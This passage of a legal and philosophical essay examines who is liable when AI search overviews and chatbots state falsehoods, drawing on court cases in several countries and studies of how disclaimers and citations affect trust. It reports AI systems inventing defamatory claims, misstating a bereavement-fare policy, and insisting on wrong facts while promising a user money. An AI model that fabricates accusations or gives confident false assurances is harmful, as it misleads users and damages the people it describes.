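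Another case may reach the Federal Court of Justice first. Vetrugno reports that on 12 May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal. The judges there could decide the appeal without addressing personality rights, the basis of the Munich order.

Vetrugno approves of the Munich ruling but overstates how far the decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich agree. The claimant in Frankfurt lost, xAI barely contested the facts in Hamburg, and the list leaves out Berlin. Vetrugno also goes too far in concluding that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. LG München I based its ruling mainly on claims that appeared in no source, so a company whose system quotes a source accurately can still argue that the statement is someone else's.

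The autocomplete ruling is a more serious difficulty. The Munich court distinguished it on the ground that an overview gives an answer, while autocomplete only suggests a question. This doesn't explain why Google should be directly responsible for its own content in an overview, but only have to act after a complaint when its own content is an autocomplete suggestion. The difference is still real for the user, and a false answer usually does more harm than a suggestive query. An appeal court could hold that Google must act on any well-founded complaint about an overview, even if the violation isn't obvious, but isn't liable for anything before the complaint. The publishers would probably still win, because they had complained and the false text had come back eight days later. Harlow would be worse off under such a rule if it had lost customers because of the false answer before finding out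 about it.

### Links and extracts in Australia

Australian judges instead ask who published the statement. Under the common law of defamation, anyone who intentionally takes part in communicating a statement can be its publisher, even if someone else wrote it. A court can therefore find that Google published a sentence without finding that the sentence was Google's own. Two cases about ordinary search results show how far this rule extends.

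Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, sued Google because searches for her name brought up extracts from a complaints website that accused her of stalking psychics. The Supreme Court of South Australia ruled for her in 2015, and Google's appeal failed in 2017. Google counted as a publisher of the extracts, even though others had written them, because its software had chosen them and displayed them on Google's page, and Google had left them there after she complained. O'Kroley had lost in the United States over a very similar display.

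The court in Duffy's case also held Google responsible for the pages behind the links, but the High Court of Australia later rejected that idea in *Google v Defteros* (2022). George Defteros was a Melbourne lawyer who had represented people involved in the city's gangland killings. Police charged him with conspiracy to murder in 2004, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year. A search for his name produced a link to a newspaper article from the time of the charges. He sued Google over the article, not the extract under the link, and the trial judge awarded him A$40,000.

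The High Court reversed the decision by five votes to two. The majority reasoned that a link only helps people reach a page, and that Google had played no part in writing the newspaper's article or deciding to publish it. The two dissenting judges thought Google did take part, because its whole business is to make such pages easy to find and open. They had a point about how people come across old articles, but their view would have made Google a publisher of almost the entire web, subject to whatever defences it could prove.

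*Defteros* gives an operator little help with a synthesized answer. The homeowner can read that Harlow's owner went to prison without clicking on anything, because the accusation is on Google's page, as the extracts about Duffy were. Google also did more than in Duffy's case, since its system composed the sentence. Authorship would matter later, if Google raised Australia's defence for people who pass on a libel innocently. That defence isn't open to the author or originator of the words, or to anyone who could have exercised editorial control before publication, so an Australian court would face the same question as the judges in Munich and Berlin.

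In 2024, New South Wales and some other Australian jurisdictions passed a statute that comes close to answering that question. It exempts search engines from liability for automated results that they aren't paid to promote, if the results only identify a web page by its title, a link, an extract or an image. The line copied from the blog about Harlow's licence fits that description. A paraphrase of the blog doesn't fit easily, and the invented prison sentence doesn't fit at all, because there is no page for it to identify.

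## What warnings and source links change

Google warns people that AI Overviews can make mistakes, and it puts links beside the text so they can check it. Operators argue that these warnings and links mean they haven't vouched for an answer. Google made this argument about its links in Munich and about its warnings in Delaware, and OpenAI made it about its warnings when Walters sued.

### Stating a claim and disowning it

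Suppose Ruth tells the homeowner, "Harlow is licensed, but don't rely on me for that." Her statement is consistent, because Harlow may be licensed even if Ruth is a poor source. It's still odd, because she gives her word and then takes it back. The homeowner would probably decide that Ruth was guessing, or ask her what she meant.

"They're licensed, I think" doesn't sound odd. Matthew Benton and Peter van Elswyk pointed out in a 2020 essay that philosophers have studied such hedges much less than plain assertions. It isn't settled whether a hedged assertion is a weak assertion or a different act. Either way, the hedge leads the homeowner to expect less from Ruth.

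A hedge is more useful if it comes with a reason. If Ruth says, "They're licensed, but I last checked in spring, so look again before you pay them," she vouches for the licence only up to the spring. The homeowner now knows that it may have lapsed since then and is responsible for checking it again before paying.

A notice that covers every answer is much less useful. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that some must be wrong. Philosophers discuss the case as a puzzle about rational belief, but it also suggests that a general admission of error does little to disown any particular claim. A reader who finds a false date can still complain, and the author can hardly claim to have withdrawn it in the preface.

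An operator would have a good argument that its notice should count for more than an author's if the notice told people that nobody had checked the text. Authors check their sentences, whereas nobody reads an AI Overview before it appears. But Google warns only that overviews make mistakes, which is true of encyclopedias too.

A blanket notice also can't help readers decide which answers to check. Suppose 9 of 100 answers are wrong, as in the test for The New York Times, and all 100 carry the same notice. An answer with the notice is then 9% likely to be wrong, the same as the overall error rate. Now suppose the notice appears on only 20 answers, including 7 of the 9 wrong ones. Then 35% of the answers with the notice are wrong (7 of 20), compared with 2.5% of those without it (2 of 80). Readers could catch 7 of the 9 errors by checking only the 20 answers with the notice.

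Neither kind of warning helps Harlow much. If Ruth says that Harlow's owner went to prison, "but don't rely on me for that", she may have been fair to the homeowner, who can look into it, but she has still spread the accusation.

### Whether readers open the links

People rarely click the links in Google's AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing data from March 2025 for 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. They made 68,879 different Google searches. Pew reran those searches in April to see which ones produced an AI summary, and 18% did. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

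The gap between 8% and 15% isn't all due to the summaries. Pew found summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words, and many people who type one word just want to reach a particular website. Some pages may also have looked different in April. The 1% figure doesn't depend on the comparison, but Pew recorded at most three links per summary and couldn't tell whether someone who ran another search was checking the answer. Still, people opened nothing after about nine in ten of the summaries they saw, so they rarely clicked to check an answer, even if every click on a result is counted as an attempt.

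Leaving the links unchecked is often sensible, since few people need to verify the year a museum opened. Pew did not separate such searches from those where an error would be expensive, so the homeowner may be more careful than the average user. People would have to take much more care for the links to be a dependable safeguard.

### What links and warnings do to trust

Links also affect people who never open them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 adults representative of the US population. They randomly varied what appeared with the text of real AI Overviews on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the text was. Links raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid.

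In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five, which were either relevant to the answer or random ones taken from another participant's question. People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones, whereas Li and Aral found no difference between good and bad links. The results may differ because Ding and colleagues showed the web address when someone moved the mouse over a citation, and an address from another person's question is often obviously wrong.

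Participants hovered over a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. This is a generous measure of checking, since hovering takes far less effort than opening a page and reading it. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but the study can't show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they were already suspicious. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations, so checking does seem to work for the few who do it.

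Operators offer links to show that they aren't asking readers to trust the answer, but the links make readers trust it more, even readers who don't know what the linked pages say. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes checking as a chain from the claim to the citation, then to the evidence in the source, and finally to the reader's validation of that evidence. Most readers stop at the citation, and the audits of AI Overviews showed that the cited page may not support the claim.

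The evidence on warnings is more limited. In Li and Aral's experiment, presenting a text as AI-generated lowered trust a little, but that result did not hold in one of their statistical checks. Adding Google's explanation of how AI Overviews work had no effect on average, but it made people who had never used generative AI more willing to trust and share the answer, perhaps because the explanation mentions "high quality web results" as a remedy for errors.

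Highlighting the passages in which the model had low confidence lowered trust, even when the display also marked other passages as high-confidence. This suggests that people reacted to the whole answer and not just to the doubtful words. They also clicked less and spent less time on the page. Giving up on an answer helps a reader only if the answer is false, and a reader who gives up hasn't found out whether it is.

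*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments on warnings, including one in which medical students used ChatGPT with its standard notice that it can make mistakes. In another, Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson gave 400 people a model's advice on law-school admission questions and on estimating numbers from images. They tried a disclaimer, highlighting, and advice that left the answer implicit. These reduced over-reliance, but people generally got no better at judging when to rely on the model. That is roughly the effect to expect from a warning that doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

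*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) compared small, bold and top-of-page disclaimers with no disclaimer and found no significant difference in how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. The survey had only 52 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect. The measure of influence is also doubtful, because people who had seen no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as those who had seen one at the top of the page (3.26).

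None of these experiments tested a small grey notice under a false accusation against a roofer, but their results give reason to doubt that such a notice makes readers more cautious.

### Three courts on the same defence

OpenAI argued in Walters's case that there had been "no listener who believed the alleged defamatory content". OpenAI (2023) wrote that the journalist had deliberately misused ChatGPT despite repeated warnings and in breach of its terms of use. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company also suggested that its outputs could never really be statements of fact because they are probabilistic. That argument goes too far, because even though chance affects the model's choice of words, the reader sees an unqualified accusation that a man embezzled money and never sees the probabilities.

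Walters argued that the warnings counted against OpenAI. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports his claim that hardly any defendant has "showed more awareness that it was circulating false information". His argument has some merit, because a company that warns of errors can't claim to be surprised by them. But if warnings counted as proof of fault, companies would be better off not warning anyone. Judge Cason instead counted them in OpenAI's favour twice, as a reason a reader like Riehl would not take the output as fact and as part of the company's effort to prevent harm.

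The warnings Riehl received were unusually specific. According to AEI, a US think tank, ChatGPT gave him the general notices and also told him that it could not open the link to the lawsuit and had no information about the period when the lawsuit was filed. It produced the false summary only after he asked again. OpenAI's expert testified that the output "contained clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags", the ABA Journal reports. Riehl knew not to trust the later answer, though a less experienced user might have thought that the later attempt had worked.

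According to Eric Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind are pointless if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. Cason's decision does not go that far, because she asked only what a reader who knew as much as Riehl would have understood. Tedone (2026) points out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court had three independent reasons for its ruling, so the warnings weren't decisive.

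In Starbuck's case, Google argued that its warnings prevented any reasonable person from relying on the output and showed that it had not acted with actual malice. Adams declined to consider either point yet. Starbuck's complaint didn't mention a disclaimer, and Google hadn't submitted one as evidence, instead asking the judge to accept its contents as common knowledge. She wanted to know what the wording was, how prominent it was at the time, and whether people looking up Starbuck had seen it. She added that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood like Starbuck's.

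Adams also noted that the two people who approached Starbuck had asked him about the accusations rather than dismissing them. In a way, both followed Google's advice to check another source, but Starbuck still had to tell a stranger that he hadn't been at the Capitol riot.

LG München I rejected Google's defence that users can compare an overview with its links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker usually remains liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. They compared the overview to a headline. German courts recognise that some people read only the front page, so a newspaper can be liable for a headline that makes a complete statement by itself, whatever the article inside says. The same applies to teasers on websites and in apps. Pew's figures suggest that the comparison is a good one, although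 the court cited no research on readers.

The court also thought that an overview would lose much of its usefulness if everyone regarded it as unreliable and had to check every link. This is a strong argument against an operator that advertises quick answers and then tells readers not to depend on them, but it is slightly overstated, because people often find fallible sources useful. They can use an overview to get a general idea of a subject and check only the parts that matter. But most people who ask whether a roofer is reliable want an answer they can act on.

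| | *Walters* | *Starbuck* | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader the court considered | One journalist with inside knowledge | People not yet identified | A sensible member of the public |
| What the court knew about warnings | General and specific warnings that the journalist had received | Only Google's account of them | An AI label, links and a menu with more information |
| Stage | After discovery | Before discovery | Fast proceedings for an interim order |
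| Whether fault mattered | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect of the warnings or links | Helped OpenAI | Undecided | Did not remove liability |

Much of the difference comes from the facts and the procedure. Cason had a full record about a single reader who hadn't believed the claim. Adams had no evidence yet, and might well give the warnings some weight once she sees them. The Munich publishers wanted protection from what future readers might believe, so one sceptical user would not have helped Google much. Google also could not use warnings to show that it had been careful, because the order did not require fault.

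The Munich case also leaves open how much a warning matters, because the judges said that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. It was labeled "Übersicht mit KI" (overview with AI), and readers had to open a menu to find more information. A prominent warning inside the answer might have changed how the court read it. But part of the disagreement is about principle. Cason expected a warned reader to verify the claim before believing it, while the Munich judges did not think a speaker could leave verification to the reader.

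### What would shift responsibility to the reader

A warning can fairly shift some responsibility to the homeowner if it identifies the doubtful claim, appears where the homeowner will see it, and gives them a practical way to check it. For example, the answer could read: "A former customer's blog says Harlow lost its licence last year. We found no other source. The state register lists current licences." If the register is one click away and the homeowner ignores it, they have little reason to complain. The sentence quoted with its source (version B) already does part of this, because anyone who reads the accusation also reads where it came from.

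A link alone does less. A homeowner who opens the link for the faithful paraphrase (C) will at least learn that the source is an angry customer. For the fraud verdict (D), the homeowner has to read nine paragraphs down to learn that the case settled. The link to the bankruptcy notice (E) helps only someone who notices the extra letter in "Harlowe". The prison sentence (F) has no source page, so any link beside it makes the answer look better supported than it is.

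Specific warnings would also carry a legal risk for the operator. If Google's system marks the claim about prison as doubtful and displays it anyway, the low confidence score would help Harlow prove negligence, though it might not prove actual malice. Google would find it difficult to argue that it took reasonable care when it published an accusation of crime that its own system had flagged. Leaving the claim out would protect both Harlow and the homeowner.

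## Where theories of testimony and liability law agree and part

Google argues in court that its links show it hasn't taken responsibility for an AI Overview. The assurance view of testimony could support this argument, because it holds that speakers give their word by freely taking responsibility for a claim, so someone who openly declines responsibility hasn't given it. LG München I considered almost the same question and reached the opposite conclusion. Theories of testimony and liability law overlap at several points like this one. Where they differ, it is often because philosophers are thinking about the homeowner, while judges are thinking about Harlow.

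### Taking responsibility and appearing to take it

Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* describes a speaker as "explicitly assuming responsibility" for the truth of a statement. German courts test for adoption by checking whether a service has visibly taken responsibility for content. The two formulas are nearly the same, but for Moran the speaker takes on responsibility through a free act, while a German judge reads the page as a sensible average user would. LG München I interpreted the overviews under the rule that only the understanding of an unbiased and sensible public counts, whatever the speaker intended. A company can therefore be bound by an assurance that it didn't intend to give and denies giving.

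Suppose Ruth jokes with a straight face that Harlow is insured, and the homeowner pays a deposit. Ruth can hardly defend herself by saying she never gave her word. A defender of the assurance view could say she is responsible for seeming to give it. But then her responsibility comes from speaking carelessly, which is closer to the German test than to Moran's view that speakers freely take on responsibility.

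Without some such extension, the assurance view implies that the sentence about prison gives no assurance. Hinchman holds that a person who tells someone something intends to entitle the hearer to believe it. Nobody at Google had seen the sentence, so nobody there intended to entitle readers to believe it.

Nickel describes a distinction by Krista Lawlor that helps explain why the German courts disagree. Lawlor separates mere assertions from assurances, which claim knowledge and are meant to end inquiry, at least for now. A student answering an exam question, for example, asserts something but doesn't expect anyone to rely on it. The Munich judges in effect treated an overview as an assurance when they said that it is complete in itself and gives readers no reason to check further. The Berlin judges saw only a new format for search results, and so treated the overview as a place to start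 looking.

Whether a publisher has given an assurance also matters in American law, though only in unusual cases. In the mushroom case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit gave *Good Housekeeping* as an example of a publisher that had taken on a duty to check. A California court had held the magazine responsible for a defective product bearing its guaranty seal. The magazine had examined the product itself and issued an express, limited warranty, which is a voluntary undertaking of the kind Moran describes. A search engine operator would come close to such an undertaking if it marked an answer "checked", but not if it warned that the answer might contain mistakes.

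### Faulty instruments and careless speakers

If an AI Overview is more like a thermometer reading than like Ruth's word, its natural legal counterpart is product liability, which doesn't depend on whether the maker vouched for anything. The Ninth Circuit observed that a compass can injure someone by exploding in their hand, but also by malfunctioning and leading them over a cliff.

Product liability poses a slight problem for the assurance view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Moran and McMyler argue that hearers could not acquire a right to complain about a false claim if testimony were only evidence. But the owner of the compass also has a complaint, and a compass provides only evidence. Moran could answer that this complaint is about a bad product, not a broken assurance. That is fair, but it means the homeowner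 might have a good complaint against Google even if nobody asserted the answer.

But courts have mostly refused to treat words as products. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), a newspaper had printed inaccurate advice about using a plant, and a reader who followed it was hurt. The court held that the article was not a defective product, so the publisher was not liable without fault under the EU's product liability directive. Like the Ninth Circuit, the court ruled on text written by people. An operator that says nobody is speaking in its overviews weakens its claim to the same protection, though its readers may still have an interest in receiving the text.

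Even if the overview were a product, the homeowner would have to identify the defect. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) explains that US law is still truly strict only about manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its design. A thermometer with a cracked tube has such a defect. For a design defect, the injured person must usually show that a reasonable alternative design existed. An overview's error looks more like a design defect, because the software that invented the prison sentence also writes the true answers. The homeowner would therefore still have to prove something close to carelessness. Product liability would not help Harlow, because it covers injuries and damaged property, not reputations.

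Norms of assertion match the law of fault more closely. Libel once carried strict liability, as Dickinson notes, which corresponds to the rule that people should assert only what is true. Negligence corresponds to a rule that they should have good grounds for what they assert. The actual malice standard requires little more than sincerity, since a public figure who sues will lose if the defendant was careless but honestly believed the story.

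Williamson's rule that people should assert only what they know fits a search engine's operator badly. Nobody at Google knows whether Harlow is licensed. If overviews count as Google's assertions, Google would break the rule even when they were right, unless a company can know things through its software. It might do so millions of times a day. Negligence law avoids this result because it judges how the company built and ran the system, rather than its grounds for a single sentence.

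The two standards agree once somebody complains. In *Large Libel Models*, Volokh thinks that ignoring notice of a particular falsehood may amount to actual malice. A company that does this is much like a speaker who repeats a story after learning that it may be false.

### When no one stands behind the claim

A homeowner who believed Ruth can refer a doubtful brother to her. The faithful paraphrase of the blog (version C) allows much the same thing, because the overview links to the blog and the brother can ask the blogger. With the invented prison sentence (F), he can ask only Google, which has no reasons to give and nobody to refer him to. Reynolds argues that a language model inherits the products of other people's testimony but doesn't supply a speaker who takes responsibility.

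Lawyers have found the same gap from Harlow's side. Section 230 normally leaves the victim of a libel free to sue whoever wrote it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, however, immunity for a program's own libels would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone."

LG München I used a similar argument against a more modest defence. Google argued that it had to act only when someone reported an obvious violation. The judges replied that the publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, because those websites had never made the claim. If Google also had no duty when only a proper investigation could show that a claim was unlawful, the publishers would have no adequate protection.

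Philosophers and lawyers draw different conclusions when a claim has no speaker. A philosopher concludes that the homeowner has nobody's word for the claim and, at best, some evidence for it, while a lawyer concludes that somebody must be held responsible in the speaker's place. Both can be right. The homeowner can decline to believe the claim, but Harlow can't protect itself that way, because it loses the job when other people believe the claim.

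The argument is strong for the invented sentence and equally strong for the merger of two firms (E). A lawsuit would rightly fail against whoever wrote the accurate notice about Harlowe, or against the newspaper that accurately reported a fraud suit (D).

The argument is weak for the faithful paraphrase, because the blogger made the accusation and Harlow can sue the blogger. Volokh accepts in a footnote that a program may still be immune if it accurately restates or summarises existing material. He borrows the distinction between new and repackaged content from Derek Bambauer, another law professor.

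Harlow might reply that the blogger is anonymous or has no money. But Volokh admits that this was already true of many people who post libels online, and Congress gave websites immunity anyway. If a penniless blogger didn't count as someone to sue, the argument would be just as strong against immunity for an ordinary link to the blog (A), and so against immunity for search engines as they have worked for decades.

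Harlow has a better argument for holding Google responsible for the paraphrase. Volokh points out that people recognise a blog post as the blogger's own speech even when they find it through Google, but they associate a program's output with the program's credibility. This argument depends on how the sentence looks to a reader, so it belongs with the adoption test and would hold even if the blogger were rich and easy to find.

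Because people need someone to sue, a court should be able to ask whether Google took reasonable care, which immunity would prevent. But Google shouldn't necessarily lose, since some harms have no wrongdoer. Dickinson gives the example of car accidents, in which the law compensates only people whom somebody has wronged. If Google had taken every reasonable care and its system had still invented the prison sentence, a US court could properly award Harlow nothing.

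The argument also doesn't identify the operator as the one responsible. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) argues that a chatbot can't be a speaker in law, so either the user or the company must be responsible for the harm its words do. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) calls it absurd to hold users liable when a model systematically defames a public figure in its responses to them. That is surely right for a homeowner who only asked a question.

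The machine can't take the blame either, because it has what *No One to Blame* (2026) calls "sanction incapacity". Brown suggests that a court might still count a chatbot as a speaker separate from the company that runs it. A theory that readily treats machines as making assertions could do harm here by supporting that view, because the company could then claim immunity under Section 230 and Harlow would be left with a claim against software.

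Finally, a plaintiff needs more than a defendant to win a lawsuit. Volokh's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"* quotes a review by Goldberg, a tort law expert. Goldberg imagines someone who learns from a friend that a certain query produces a libel about them, but who can't find out which neighbours or colleagues have seen it. He expects this person to have trouble proving causation and damages, and thinks it more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much.

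### Why repeating a libel counts as making it

Philosophers distinguish sharply between asserting that Harlow lost its licence and quoting someone who says so. The distinction mostly doesn't matter in US libel law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory* gives the old maxim, "Tale bearers are as bad as the tale makers." Under the repetition rule, or republication rule, a person who passes on a false accusation can be liable for it even after naming the source.

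It also describes a Rhode Island case from 1985, in which a newspaper reported a rumour that a local developer was guilty of arson. The newspaper said that some residents "stretch available facts" and that fire officials suspected local children. On any theory of testimony, the newspaper hadn't vouched for the rumour, but the court held that the report could be defamatory.

The rule makes good sense as protection for the person described, because a homeowner who reads a quoted accusation against Harlow may well hire someone else without deciding whether it is true. The rule is hard to justify by what speakers owe their hearers, since a hearer who knows the source of an accusation can judge how much weight to give it.

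Several exceptions restore the distinction where people have a good reason to know about an accusation. One protects fair and substantially accurate reports of court cases and other government proceedings. It would protect the newspaper that reported the suit against Harlow, but probably not an overview that described the suit as a verdict. A minority of courts also protect neutral reports of newsworthy accusations.

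Another exception covers private conversations. A father may tell his daughter about a rumour that her fiancé is an embezzler, even if he thinks it false, so long as he presents it as a rumour. Ruth could probably rely on this exception if she told her neighbour there was a rumour about Harlow. Google would find it harder to rely on, because it has no such relationship with the homeowner.

Section 230 largely abolishes the repetition rule online. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court protected a woman who had forwarded an email containing accusations against a man, though it admitted that such broad immunity had "disturbing implications". The statute is in one way closer than the common law to the philosophers' view, because it distinguishes a person's own claims from other people's. But it also protects bloggers who paste in somebody else's accusation without comment,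 and most philosophers would say those bloggers had asserted it.

Immunity limits what a court can order without changing what the homeowner was told. If courts decide that Section 230 covers the faithful paraphrase, Google could lawfully keep telling homeowners that Harlow has no licence, even after Harlow sends it a copy of the current one. But Ruth would owe a neighbour a correction if she had given the neighbour the same false information, and a statute about lawsuits is no reason to think that Google owes its readers less.

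The reader can also lose the right to sue while Harlow keeps it. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that people who accept a disclaimer may give up their own right to sue over an error, but not the rights of someone the error defames.

### Who vouches and who is liable

The table compares the theories with the law on a libel claim by Harlow. "Strictly" means on Moran's view, which requires a free undertaking, and "by appearance" means that looking like someone who has given one is enough. On the instrument view, Google vouches at most for its system's general reliability, not for any of the six claims. The US entries assume that Harlow can prove fault, and those for D, E and F also assume that courts will deny Google immunity, which seems likely. The German entries concern an order to stop, for which Harlow needn't prove fault.

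| Version | Who vouches for the claim about Harlow | Who is liable in the US | Who is liable in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: link with snippet | The blogger; Google only points | The blogger | The blogger; Google only if it ignores notice of an obvious violation |
| B: quotation with its source | The blogger; Google vouches only for the quotation | The blogger; Google is probably immune | The blogger; Google probably only after notice |
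| C: faithful paraphrase of a false page | Strictly, the blogger; by appearance, Google too | The blogger; Google's position is open | The blogger, and Google if other courts follow Munich |
| D: overstatement of a true page | Strictly, nobody; by appearance, Google | Google | Google |
| E: merger of two firms | Strictly, nobody; by appearance, Google | Google | Google |
| F: claim in no source | Strictly, nobody; by appearance, Google | Google | Google |

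On the strict view, Google is least exposed to liability when a person has fully vouched for the accusation, and most exposed when nobody has. So Google's liability can't be based on Google having given its word in Moran's sense. Liability works more like a substitute for vouching, giving Harlow someone to complain to when there is no speaker.

The appearance test fits the table much better, and it differs from US law mainly when a search engine paraphrases a blogger's false claim. American courts ask who supplied the falsehood, which in this case is the blogger. For the Munich judges, changing the wording could be enough to make the search engine responsible.

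### Whether the law needs a theory of assertion

Dickinson would probably regard much of this comparison as unnecessary. He argues that libel depends on publication and culpability, and has never required the defendant to write or speak the words. He cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a telephone directory printed an auto repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The telephone company controlled the printing, and the mistake was enough to support a libel claim, whether or not the company believed the words or meant to say them.

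He is right that control can make a company liable for words it never asserted. Vetrugno similarly says that a company's board can be accountable for an AI system's output without understanding every piece of it. That doesn't mean the directors asserted each piece, just as the owner of a loudspeaker doesn't assert whatever people say through it. The long dispute about whether language models have beliefs therefore matters very little to Harlow.

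But the objection holds only for the part of the law that Dickinson describes. Before a US court reaches publication and fault, it may have to decide under Section 230 whether the information came from someone else, and the paraphrase shows how hard that can be. A German court that applies the adoption test has to decide when a company has visibly taken responsibility for a claim. Both courts need some account of the difference between passing on a claim and making it, though they don't need a theory of the mind.

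The homeowner needs such an account even more, to show that Google owed its readers any care. The best available argument is that Google invited readers to rely on the answer, which is very close to what Hinchman means by "telling".

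## Who answers for a deployed system and who corrects it

Google trains the model behind AI Overviews, runs the search engine and displays the answer, so anyone with a complaint about an overview at least knows which company to send it to. Other systems often involve several companies. Suppose Harlow Roofing, until now the victim, becomes a deployer by adding a chatbot to its own website, using a model that it rents from an AI company. The chatbot tells the homeowner that Harlow guarantees its roofs for ten years, and the homeowner is unhappy to learn that the guarantee lasts only two.

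### What each party can see and change

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Its training data and its own tests | The model and its training |
| Operator of a search engine | The query, the retrieved pages and the answer | Retrieval, instructions, filters, display, and whether an answer appears |
| Deployer, such as Harlow | Its own policies and its customers' conversations | The chatbot's instructions and documents, and whether to keep the chatbot |
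| User | The question, the answer and any links | The question, and whether to rely on the answer |

A model's maker has the most control over how it writes, but may not know what its training data contains about a particular person. Someone complained to the Dutch privacy regulator, seeking a copy of all the personal data about them that OpenAI had used in training. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over the case. According to its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI answered that its training data wasn't indexed by person. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this wouldn't find everything about someone. OpenAI searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing.

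Harlow, however, knows how long its guarantee lasts. It can put the terms in the chatbot's instructions, test it with a few dozen questions about guarantees, or have the chatbot pass such questions to an employee. So it is reasonable for Harlow to answer to the homeowner for what its chatbot says about Harlow's business. The argument is weaker if the chatbot says that a rival roofer is bankrupt, because Harlow may know no more about that than the model maker does. But Harlow could still have limited the chatbot to questions about its own work.

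### A bereavement fare and a promise of 100,000 yuan

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline was in much the same position as Harlow. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back at full price, applied within a week of asking, and spent months trying to get the money. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada didn't pay.

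Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

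Rivers was surely right that Air Canada was responsible for its own website, but his finding of carelessness had little support. The airline gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked or how it had been tested, and he more or less inferred the lack of care from the wrong answer. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he couldn't show what reasonable care would have been, and an airline that submitted its test records might have done better than Air Canada did. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

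The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for the company in a case it announced on 29 December 2025. The judgment isn't public, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a summary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The most detailed Chinese account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), which journalists from the Chinese courts' newspaper wrote for Zhejiang province's legal newspaper, 浙江法治报.

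In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him wrong information about one of the campuses. When he objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and said he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. After he pasted in details from the university's website, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, seeking 9,999 yuan.

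The court held that the company had promised Liang nothing. An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't be a company's agent, representative or even its messenger. The company had not used the model to make or convey a promise of its own. Public attitudes and business custom did not yet give Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise. Nothing the company had done showed that it agreed to be bound by whatever the model wrote.

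Liang also said that the wrong information had cost him a chance to apply. The court classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so he had to prove fault. It held that a provider must strictly screen out legally prohibited content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and take the industry's usual measures to improve accuracy. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, comments in the newspaper that providers must succeed in keeping out prohibited content but only have to make a proper effort to be accurate. The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and its system retrieved documents to improve its answers. Liang had no evidence of any loss, and neither side appealed.

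### Why the results differ

The Canadian and Chinese cases mostly dealt with different questions, so they don't show that Canadian law binds companies to their chatbots' words and Chinese law doesn't. Rivers never decided whether the chatbot had made a contract for Air Canada. He asked whether the airline had been careless and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The Hangzhou court also looked for fault when it considered the wrong information.

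The facts were also very different. Air Canada sets its own fares, but the Chinese company had nothing to do with the university. Moffatt bought tickets because of the chatbot's answer, whereas Liang was already arguing with the chatbot when it offered him money. The Chinese company also had evidence that it had taken care.

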